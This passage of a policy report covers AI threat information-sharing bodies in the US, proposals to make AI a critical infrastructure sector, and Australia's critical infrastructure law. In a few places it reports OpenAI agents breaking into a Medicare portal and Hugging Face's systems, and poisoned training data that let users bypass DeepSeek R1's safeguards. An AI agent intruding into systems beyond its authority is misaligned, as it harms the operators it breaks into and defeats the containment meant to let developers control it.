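In its AI Action Plan of 23 July 2025, the administration told the Department of Homeland Security to set up the AI-ISAC with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the National Cyber Director's office. Cybersecurity Dive reported that it would be the first ISAC for a technology rather than an industry.

On 3 February 2026 Nick Andersen, then CISA's head of cybersecurity and soon afterwards its acting director, said that a "pre-decisional memo" on the centre, with a couple of options, was circulating among the agencies and that he knew of no launch date, according to Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says*. CyberScoop's *What’s next for DHS’s forthcoming replacement critical infrastructure protection panel* reported that Andersen also wanted to avoid a government body that ran parallel to industry's own efforts.

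Parallel efforts to the centre proposed in the Action Plan already existed, including a separate, private body with the same name. This AI-ISAC announced its launch in October 2025 at the Kennedy Space Center in Florida, where it shares a home with an association of similar bodies (AI-ISAC's *Artificial Intelligence Information Sharing & Analysis Center Launches, Kennedy Space Center* (2025)). It promises to unite government, industry and researchers, but its launch announcement named no model developer as a member. There may also have been an earlier AI-ISAC, since Redefining CyberSecurity's podcast *How the Newly-Formed AI-ISAC is Protecting Businesses from Emerging Cybersecurity Threats* interviewed a different executive director of a body with that name. Because of the shared name, a hospital that wants to report an attack on its AI system could easily contact the wrong organisation.

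The White House's AI task force has taken up some of the same work. On 12 November it discussed how to get banks, energy companies and emergency services to report AI-powered attacks without fear of legal consequences. It also discussed national standards for how developers report safety incidents and share cybersecurity information, according to EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (2026), which relays a Reuters report. One of its three subcommittees deals with incident reporting and response. The task force's work has not yet produced a rule or a new channel for sharing information.

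### Who should belong to it

The Action Plan describes a centre that would share AI threat information "across U.S. critical infrastructure sectors". On a narrow reading, its members would be the banks, hospitals and utilities that use AI, and AI developers could take part only by invitation, if at all.

Others want the developers at the centre of it. Banerjee and Aarne propose an AI-ISAC in which frontier developers and national security agencies warn each other, mainly about tampering. In 2025 a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator put malicious text into public code repositories. DeepSeek's R1 model was trained on it, and users could then bypass the model's safeguards. A foreign intelligence service could do the same more carefully. A spy agency might hear of such a plan, but only the developer can check its training data. Gekker and colleagues also want channels that connect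 AI developers, other companies and government. The experts they consulted ranked this sixth for cost-effectiveness, a little lower than for importance. A wider version would also include data centres, in line with a proposal to make AI a critical infrastructure sector, described in CyberScoop's *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector* (2026).

The IT-ISAC, the technology industry's existing information-sharing centre, thinks the government shouldn't create a new one for AI. In *Leverage Existing ISACs to Share AI Threat Information*, it argues that AI is one of many tools attackers use, and that nobody has set up an ISAC for phishing. It says existing centres see the whole range of threats, know their own industries, and already discuss AI threats and exchange reports through a national council. It adds that the government can already share any intelligence it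 has about AI threats with these centres.

The IT-ISAC would compete with a new centre for members and attention, so its view isn't disinterested. Still, four incidents give some idea of how far each design would have helped:

| Incident | Centre for companies that use AI | Centre that includes developers | Existing ISACs only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Espionage with Anthropic's model, 2025 | Targets could compare strange activity | Anthropic could warn all industries and its rivals | Same, if Anthropic contacted enough of them |
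| OpenAI agent in the Medicare portal, June 2026 | Little help, as the victim had noticed nothing | Other developers could check their own agents, once OpenAI spoke up | Little help |
| OpenAI models in Hugging Face's systems, July 2026 | Hugging Face could warn other companies | The two companies could compare records | Same, if both belonged to one ISAC |
| Poisoned training data in DeepSeek R1, 2025 | Little help, as users couldn't see the data | Developers could search their data for the same text | Little help, as few members train models |

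The IT-ISAC's argument is strong for attacks in which people use AI against ordinary systems. A bank that receives a fraudulent email needs much the same warning whether a person or a model wrote it. The argument is weaker when the model itself is the target, or when a developer's own agent is the intruder. The IT-ISAC doesn't discuss either case in its article.

A centre for users alone does worst, because it leaves out the companies with the most to report. Including developers helps in all four rows, but only if they choose to share what they know. OpenAI took weeks to tell Services Australia about the Medicare breach, and membership of a voluntary centre wouldn't have forced it to report sooner. An ISAC is designed for members who face the same attackers, but when one member's agent has broken into another's systems, the first member's lawyers may not want it to disclose the breach.

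The case for data centres relies more on forecasts, since none of the four incidents is known to have started in one. Many data centre owners are also large cloud companies that can use the existing information-sharing centres.

A small group of developers with its own analysts would probably be enough, if those analysts were required to send useful warnings to the existing ISACs. Banks and hospitals wouldn't need to pay for another membership, and a small vendor like C could hear about attacks through the ISAC it already belongs to. The group would also need foreign partners, as the Space ISAC has, because a developer's agent can break into an Australian website as easily as an American one.

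### The developers' own exchange and CISA's playbook

Part of that group exists as the Frontier Model Forum, a nonprofit that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI set up in 2023 and that Amazon and Meta joined later. In March 2025 it announced that all its members had signed an agreement to share information about vulnerabilities in models and their safeguards, threats to the developers or from misuse of their models, and worrying new capabilities.

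The Forum is a natural place for developers to tell each other which patterns of requests to look for. Banks, hospitals and vendors like C aren't members. Little is public about how much the member companies share or how quickly. Outsiders can't tell, for example, whether Anthropic's rivals heard about the espionage campaign in September or only read about it in November.

CISA's channel is broader but less formal. On 14 January 2025 the agency published a playbook for sharing information about AI security incidents, written through its Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative, a partnership with companies and other agencies. The playbook sets out voluntary processes (CISA (2025)) for companies that supply, develop or adopt AI. It contains checklists of what to report, such as which AI system was affected and how the attack worked, and explains what CISA may do with the information. The FBI, the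 NSA's AI Security Center, Google, IBM and Microsoft helped to write it, according to WaterISAC's *CISA Releases the JCDC AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook and Fact Sheet* (2025). ISACs are good at passing on this kind of news, and the WaterISAC told water companies about the playbook two days after it came out.

Drafting the document may have mattered as much as the document itself. Officials and companies rehearsed AI incidents together, and Eric Wenger, a director at Cisco, said the exercises let companies look officials "in the eye" and see how they would use the companies' information (Axios' *Feds debut new plan for reporting AI security threats* (2025)). Those involved told Axios they had spent three and a half years building trust.

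This kind of trust depends on particular people, and many of them left. CISA's director and other senior officials were due to leave six days later, when President Trump took office. Scale AI's head of security told Axios that his company planned to keep sharing anyway. CISA has not published how many reports it has received through the playbook's process, so there is no good way to judge whether the process works.

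### ANCHOR-CI and its disputed legal protection

ISACs deal mostly with daily warnings. For long-term planning, US infrastructure companies used to meet officials through the Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council (CIPAC), founded in 2006. The Department of Homeland Security closed it in March 2025 and announced a replacement on 1 July 2026, the Alliance of National Councils for Homeland Operational Resilience – Critical Infrastructure (ANCHOR-CI).

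CISA's ANCHOR-CI framework has four types of council, which cover single sectors, problems that cross sectors, regions, and industries that don't fit the traditional sectors (Edwards (2026), in *CISA Forms ANCHOR-CI Framework to Strengthen Critical Infrastructure Security*). AI developers are an obvious candidate for the last type. They could have a council without waiting for the AI-ISAC, but an advisory council that meets to discuss risks would not replace analysts who send out warnings the same day.

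Sources disagree about whether the new council, ANCHOR-CI, keeps the legal protections that the old one, CIPAC, gave its members. Smart Cities Dive reported that ANCHOR-CI lacks CIPAC's liability protections. Errol Weiss, security chief at the health industry's ISAC, said companies had counted on those protections when they talked candidly about vulnerabilities. A public power association had earlier told Congress that the protections were critical, according to CyberScoop. But FDD's *Washington Aims To Get Cyber Collaboration Back on Track* (2026) states that ANCHOR-CI preserves CIPAC's legal protections.

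The legal texts mostly support FDD. ANCHOR-CI rests on section 871 of the Homeland Security Act, as did CIPAC, according to DHS's *Notice of the Renewal of the Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council Charter* (2024). Section 871 lets the department exempt a committee from the law that normally requires open meetings and public records of them, but it does not give anyone immunity from lawsuits. An opinion article in CyberScoop points out that people can still request the records of an exempt committee under the Freedom of Information Act.

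The new council probably offers the same protection as the old one, which was less than many members believed. Their worry is still reasonable, because the 2015 Sharing Act covers a malicious address that a company mentions in a meeting but may not cover an admission that the company's backups don't work. If Congress wants companies to make such admissions to officials, it would have to protect those admissions explicitly.

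Jennifer Lyn Walker of the WaterISAC also disliked the two-year limit on ANCHOR-CI. Section 871 imposed the same limit on CIPAC, and the department kept renewing the council. The last renewal was in November 2024, four months before the department abolished it, so a longer term wouldn't have helped much. CIPAC was fragile because one official could end it, and one official can also end its successor, ANCHOR-CI.

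One real change is that CISA's director now has the final say over membership, according to FDD. Industries used to choose their own representatives. CISA can therefore bring people together faster and could invite a model developer that the established industries had overlooked, but it could also leave out a critic. FDD recommends that CISA publish its criteria and explain its choices, which would take very little effort.

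### CISA after the cuts

Nearly all of these channels lead to CISA, which has lost about a third of its staff, or roughly 1,000 people, since the start of 2025. In September 2026 it was preparing to hire about 250 people (Cybersecurity Dive's *CISA is on the verge of filling hundreds of critical vacancies* (2026)). That would replace about a quarter of those who left, and new staff need time to earn companies' trust.

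The agency also has no confirmed director. Starks (2026), in *Could Nick Andersen's leadership outlast the clock on his acting role?*, reported in November that Andersen's legal time limit as acting director was running out and that the White House had no nominee. Leaders of both parties on the House homeland security committee praised him, and a former department official said morale had recovered. But Mark Montgomery of FDD said a confirmed director would help CISA compete for its priorities in Washington. CISA's absence from public discussions about the White House's AI task force suggests he is right. Geller (2026), in *As the White House touts its AI task force*, reported that CISA was still missing from those discussions a month after the task force was created, and that experts warned the task force could have trouble working with infrastructure operators as a result.

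Rather than keep waiting, some of the largest companies, AT&T and Mastercard among them, set up their own body in February 2026 to prepare for a major crisis, called the Alliance for Critical Infrastructure (Geller, 2026, *New cybersecurity industry coalition aims to lead US critical infrastructure protection*). Unlike companies of that size, a county hospital can't manage with less federal help, and the centre that used to serve many such public bodies for free now charges them.

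The Multi-State Information Sharing and Analysis Center (MS-ISAC) serves state, local, tribal and territorial governments and belongs to a nonprofit, the Center for Internet Security. Its federal funding ended on 30 September 2025. By February 2026 more than 3,000 organisations had signed up as paying members, and 24 states had joined in some form (Route Fifty's *Feds pledge beefed up information-sharing amid new cyber strategy* (2026)). About 18,000 organisations had belonged when membership was free, so a warning about a flaw in a widely used AI product might now reach only about one in six of them directly. Those that dropped out are probably the small ones with the weakest defences.

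### OpenAI's pilot with the states' centre

On 3 September 2026 the Center for Internet Security announced a pilot with OpenAI. State and local bodies of different sizes, including MS-ISAC members, will use OpenAI's technology to find weaknesses in their systems, check that they are real and decide which to fix first. The partners will then publish guidance for others (Center for Internet Security, 2026). They haven't said whether the pilot involves any payment.

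The help is welcome because many local governments have fewer than five people working on security, according to SC Media's *Center for Internet Security partners with OpenAI for AI cybersecurity pilot* (2026). A good model could save them weeks of work. Supplier funding is also normal in this field. Technology companies pay for the IT-ISAC, and satellite companies pay for the Space ISAC.

In those centres, however, the companies mainly pay to protect themselves. MS-ISAC's members are customers of AI suppliers and potential victims of their systems. If an OpenAI agent got into a county's website, the county might report it to MS-ISAC, whose staff would then have to investigate OpenAI, their partner, perhaps with OpenAI's own tools. This scenario is more plausible because OpenAI already knew about the Medicare breach when it announced the pilot, and did not tell Services Australia until a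 week later.

Nothing suggests that OpenAI has tried to influence what MS-ISAC tells its members. The partnership is more likely to bias that advice in ways that are hard to notice. MS-ISAC has lost its federal funding and may hesitate to criticise a company that equips its members, and a pilot with only one supplier is likely to lead it to recommend that supplier's kind of product. OpenAI may also learn which local governments have which unrepaired flaws, depending on terms that the partners haven't published.

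The Center for Internet Security could deal with most of this through the contract. It could publish the terms, limit what OpenAI keeps, reserve the right to publish unfavourable results, and have a different company's model check some of the same systems. It could also assign incidents involving OpenAI to analysts outside the pilot. Public funding would remove more of the conflict, but the federal government has just withdrawn it, and small towns may have no realistic alternative to OpenAI's tools.

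## Proposals to make AI a critical infrastructure sector

The US government recognises 16 critical infrastructure sectors, including energy, finance, health care and information technology, and each has a federal agency that helps it prepare for attacks and failures. Terrence Kelly and Jessica Maksimov want the president to add AI as the 17th. They made their case in *The Invisible Backbone* (August 2026), a report from Americans for Responsible Innovation, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI policy.

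Making AI a critical infrastructure sector would give AI companies a government contact, better warnings and some help in an emergency, but it wouldn't give anyone the power to inspect them or make them fix security weaknesses. Australian law does attach duties to critical infrastructure, but it doesn't explicitly address AI.

### What the AI sector would include

Kelly and Maksimov define the sector as the organisations, facilities, technologies and industries whose "primary purpose" is to develop, train, deploy and operate AI systems. They divide it into four parts:

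| Part | What it includes | In the running example |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Design, training, weights, evaluation and specialised software | Developer A |
| Computing | Data centres and the hardware that runs AI | Cloud company B's AI data centres |
| Hardware supply | Chip design, chip factories and their suppliers | None of the three |
| Delivery | Platforms that serve models to customers at scale | A and B, and perhaps vendor C |

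The words "primary purpose" probably exclude B's ordinary data centres, but power and network links built specially for AI would count. C's position is unclear because it serves customers, but perhaps not "at scale". To settle such cases, Kelly and Maksimov propose that CISA and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) classify AI systems by how advanced they are, who uses them and for what, and how much harm they could do. C's assistant might then qualify because it can start payments, even though C is small.

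### The argument from dependence and concentration

US law defines critical infrastructure as systems so vital that losing them would have a "debilitating impact" on security, the economy, or public health or safety. In 2021 CISA proposed four tests that a new sector must meet: its members perform a common function, their failure would be debilitating, existing rules manage the risk poorly, and the sector would benefit from the coordination that designation brings.

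Americans for Responsible Innovation has good evidence that AI is widely used. In a 2024 Ernst & Young survey, 64% of federal employees and 51% of state and local employees said they used AI applications daily or several times a week. The Food and Drug Administration uses AI to review drug applications. But wide use doesn't mean that an outage would be debilitating. If one provider's model stopped working, many of those employees would go back to doing tasks such as writing emails themselves. Kelly and Maksimov don't estimate what an outage would cost or how long agencies could manage without AI.

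The risk of tampering is a stronger argument for making AI a critical infrastructure sector. In July 2025 an attacker inserted malicious instructions into the official version of Amazon Q Developer, a coding assistant with 964,000 installations that programmers add to their coding software. The instructions failed to run only because they contained a syntax error. A similar attack on a model could spread further, since many products rely on a few models. NIST calls this shared reliance an "algorithmic monoculture".

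Still, Amazon's cloud business probably already belonged to the information technology sector, so sector status hadn't prevented the attack. The proposal's most dramatic example, Iran's March 2026 attack on Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates, shows that hostile states see such buildings as targets, but a US designation would do little to protect them there.

Kelly and Maksimov also describe how AI depends on other infrastructure. Large power transformers can take months or years to replace, and most AI data centres have only short-term backup power. A bank could pay for two AI suppliers and lose both if their data centres relied on the same substation and it failed. No single company is well placed to spot these shared dependencies, so it would be useful for a federal agency to map them.

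The report leaves the choice of agency open, but Maksimov told CyberScoop that CISA makes the most sense. It already leads eight sectors, has a legal mission to protect infrastructure, and has experience with problems that cross industries.

### What designation does in the United States

A sector's lead agency, officially called a "sector risk management agency", assesses the sector's risks with CISA and brings companies and officials together. Matt Hayden, a former assistant secretary of homeland security, told CyberScoop that designating a sector puts its companies in a special category for federal help. This help is often free and includes incident response, security software and tailored threat intelligence.

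The intelligence would probably be the most valuable part for A, because the government may learn of a plan to steal A's weights before A does. A has little need for free software, which would help C more if C counted as part of the sector.

The help also depends on how well the lead agency understands AI. Lead agencies had to submit assessments of AI risks in their sectors by January 2024. GAO found gaps in these assessments, including in how agencies identified risks and evaluated how serious they were.

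None of this lets a lead agency order A to do anything. Lead agencies can define and enforce security requirements only where Congress has given them that power in another law, although *From Frontier to Shadow AI* (Baruwal Chhetri, Tariq and colleagues, 2026) describes the 2024 presidential memorandum behind the system as empowering them to do so. For example, bank examiners can look at C because of the Bank Service Company Act, and could do so even if finance had never been on the list.

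Without a law that clearly authorizes it, an agency may be unable to impose cybersecurity requirements even in a critical sector. Water has been a critical sector for more than 20 years, and the Environmental Protection Agency is the lead federal agency for it. In March 2023 the agency relied on an old drinking water law to tell states to include cybersecurity in their routine inspections of water systems. Three states sued, an appeals court put the instruction on hold, and the agency withdrew it that October.

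Designating AI as a critical infrastructure sector would come closest to creating a duty through CIRCIA, the 2022 incident reporting law, which Kelly and Maksimov say would then apply to AI companies. But nobody has to report under CIRCIA until CISA's rule takes effect, and the proposed rule already covers most companies above small-business size in the existing sectors. If A counts as an information technology company, it may have to report even without the designation. The law also concerns incidents that a company suffers, so A wouldn't have to report that its agent had broken into a hospital.

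The proposal's effect on security therefore depends heavily on what Congress would add to the designation. Americans for Responsible Innovation suggests that Congress direct CISA to set up a task force to audit the physical, cyber and personnel security of AI data centres, and to develop "enforceable" standards with the companies. These measures would improve security more than the designation itself. However, the audits would mainly cover buildings, machines and staff, and might not cover how A contains its agents or what C's assistant is allowed to do.

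### How Australia attaches duties to assets

Australia's Security of Critical Infrastructure Act 2018 covers 11 sectors, but most duties apply to particular assets, such as ports or power stations, that fit one of the Act's definitions. Their operators must report cyber incidents and give the government details for a register. Operators of many kinds of asset must also keep a risk management programme that covers computer security, suppliers, staff and physical hazards.

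The Australian government can also intervene in an emergency. If an incident seriously threatens the country's stability, defence or security and no other law offers a workable response, the home affairs minister can authorise officials to demand information or direct the operator to act. In a cyber attack, the Australian Signals Directorate can work on the operator's systems as a last resort if the prime minister and defence minister agree. CISA has no comparable power over US software companies.

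The Act does cover data storage and processing, so B can fall under it. Whether it does currently depends on B's customers, according to *Under lock and (SO)CI*, an analysis by the Australian law firm HWL Ebsworth. B has duties if it knows that it handles data critical to the government or to another infrastructure asset, and the operators of those assets must tell their data providers when they handle such data.

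This works poorly along an AI supply chain. Suppose an Australian power company buys C's assistant and tells C that the assistant will handle critical data. C might not tell A, whose model reads the same data. Running a model is arguably data processing, but A has duties only if it knows what the data is. The Act also excludes assets outside Australia, so it wouldn't cover A's servers in California. Nicholls's *Submission on the Security of Critical Infrastructure Act 2018 review* called the lack of explicit coverage for AI services a critical gap.

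The minister can fill some gaps by naming individual assets, much as the British Treasury names suppliers to the financial sector. When Parliament considered an earlier amendment, the Department of Home Affairs said this power could cover any especially sensitive data provider that the definition missed, according to iTnews' *Home Affairs downplays gov data gaps in critical infrastructure regime*.

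### The Australian review and the planned reform

*Independent Review of the Security of Critical Infrastructure Act 2018* (Slay, 2026) concluded that the Act needs major change. Slay received 50 public submissions and 89 survey responses, and held discussions with more than 600 people. Participants credited the Act with making boards more aware of security, but most respondents thought it wasn't equipped for new threats, including AI. Many wanted it to cover AI services and the largest cloud companies.

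Slay's findings also show that legal duties can be weaker than they look. Boards commonly vouch for their own risk programmes, and some companies complained that they were paying to comply while competitors were not. Slay recommended replacing the "light touch" approach with real penalties and suggested that qualified outsiders check the programmes. She was more cautious about AI, advising Home Affairs to examine its impact and consider new kinds of asset, but she didn't recommend adding AI services outright.

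The government accepted all six recommendations, according to the Department of Home Affairs' *Consultation opens on critical infrastructure reforms*, and consulted on 21 measures in July 2026. *SOCI Act 2.0* (2026), a summary by the law firm Allens, lists eight areas, from undersea cables to research, in which the department wants to add or redefine kinds of asset, but AI services have no separate category.

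Under a simpler test, a data centre's status would depend on the provider's size, services and certification rather than, as now, on what its customers say about their data. The consultation's starting point is a threshold of 1 megawatt of capacity for computing equipment, according to MinterEllison's *Doubling down*. One rack of recent AI servers can draw more than 100 kilowatts, so fewer than ten racks would reach that level, and almost any serious AI data centre in Australia would qualify. HWL Ebsworth notes the risk that a small provider with very sensitive data could fall outside the new test.

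Another measure would clarify that incidents caused by AI agents count, even if no human user was directly involved. Allens points out that the wider definition would also affect the minister's power to intervene. If A's agent broke into the power company, the company would clearly have to report it, and the minister might be able to intervene at the company. Neither change would require A to report. The government is addressing that separately, through the AI regulator it planned after the Medicare breach.

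The reform might give C new duties if it manages systems for the power company. Outside companies with practical control over an asset would have to cooperate with its operator and warn it of serious problems. The operator would have to collect evidence that its important suppliers are secure, and a contractual promise would no longer be enough. This is sensible, but a power company that asks A for evidence will have as little bargaining power as a bank.

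Some AI use would escape an operator's risk programme altogether, because the operator can't assess a supplier it doesn't know it has. Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues interviewed people at 27 Australian operators in communications, energy and water between December 2025 and April 2026. At 26 of them, interviewees described staff using public AI tools without approval. The other had blocked such tools early. These are managers' impressions, and the researchers found no major incident.

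### Objections to a new US sector

Hayden expects frontier models to count as critical infrastructure one day, but thinks this could happen through an existing sector, such as information technology. Under ANCHOR-CI, the new system of advisory councils, CISA's director can add individual companies to existing sectors. A and B could therefore join a sector without a presidential memorandum. *ANCHOR-CI could fix 20 years of broken government-industry collaboration*, a CyberScoop article by a former CISA official, suggests that a council spanning several sectors could deal with AI threats.

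Kelly and Maksimov would reply that AI has risks of its own, including poisoned training data and stolen weights, and that no agency is responsible for addressing them. American Security Project's *Securing U.S. AI Infrastructure* (2026) similarly says that no federal agency leads the national response to an attack on data centres. Both are right that somebody should be clearly responsible, but the president could assign that job within the information technology sector, which CISA already leads, and find out fairly quickly whether AI companies need anything more.

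Hayden noted that space and cloud companies have also argued for sector status. In 2024 President Biden renewed the list of critical infrastructure sectors without adding space or the bioeconomy. Officials said space was already part of so many sectors that a separate one made no sense, and that the bioeconomy's risks weren't distinctive enough. Americans for Responsible Innovation responds that AI's risks are distinctive and that AI, unlike space, has no regulator that can adequately address its risks.

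This deals with the bioeconomy better than with space. Much of the case for an AI sector is that AI has become part of every other sector, but officials gave a similar reason for refusing to make space a sector. Kelly and Maksimov could fairly reply that electricity and communications are also part of every other sector, and both are on the list. The space decision doesn't rule out an AI sector, but it suggests that being part of every other sector isn't enough to justify one.

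Hayden also predicts a fight over which agency would lead. The Commerce Department tests frontier models and the Treasury runs the Gold Eagle clearinghouse, so both could claim the role. He said the attempt to give space its own sector had been "as complicated as trying to find an owner". Maksimov replies that AI needs an agency able to coordinate all the others, which is CISA's job. That is a good reason to choose CISA, but it won't stop other agencies from competing for the role.

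Bob Kolasky, who used to run CISA's National Risk Management Center, agrees that CISA is well placed and expects OpenAI, Anthropic and data centre operators to become critical infrastructure eventually. He is less sure that a 17th sector would work, because the 16 existing ones are "all over the place" in how they function. CISA is also short of staff, and arguing for eighteen months over which agency should lead would delay help it could offer AI companies now.

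### What designation would need to improve security

Congress would have to add a legally binding security standard for A, covering both the theft of model weights and the containment of agents. It would also have to give someone the right to inspect A and order repairs. Threat briefings would then be more useful, because an inspector could check whether A had acted on a warning. A would need a separate duty to report break-ins by its own agents.

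B mostly needs rules about keeping its services running. The government could require it to tell regulators which substations, network links and sites its AI services depend on, and to practise moving important customers elsewhere in case one fails. Regulators could then warn a bank that its two suppliers depend on the same substation, without publishing details that attackers could use.

C is harder because so many vendors are like it. Suppose one inspection takes five people four weeks, or 20 person-weeks, and an inspector works 45 weeks a year. Inspecting 15 large developers and cloud companies every year would take 15 × 20 ÷ 45, or about seven inspectors. Inspecting 500 vendors would take about 222 inspectors, nearly as many people as CISA was preparing to hire this autumn for all its work.

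It would make more sense to base an AI vendor's duties on what its product can do. A vendor whose assistant can start payments or operate a switch could be required to pay for an independent assessment that all its customers and their regulators would accept, while one whose assistant only explains opening hours could be exempt. CISA could still offer both vendors its free services, whether or not they belong to a designated sector.
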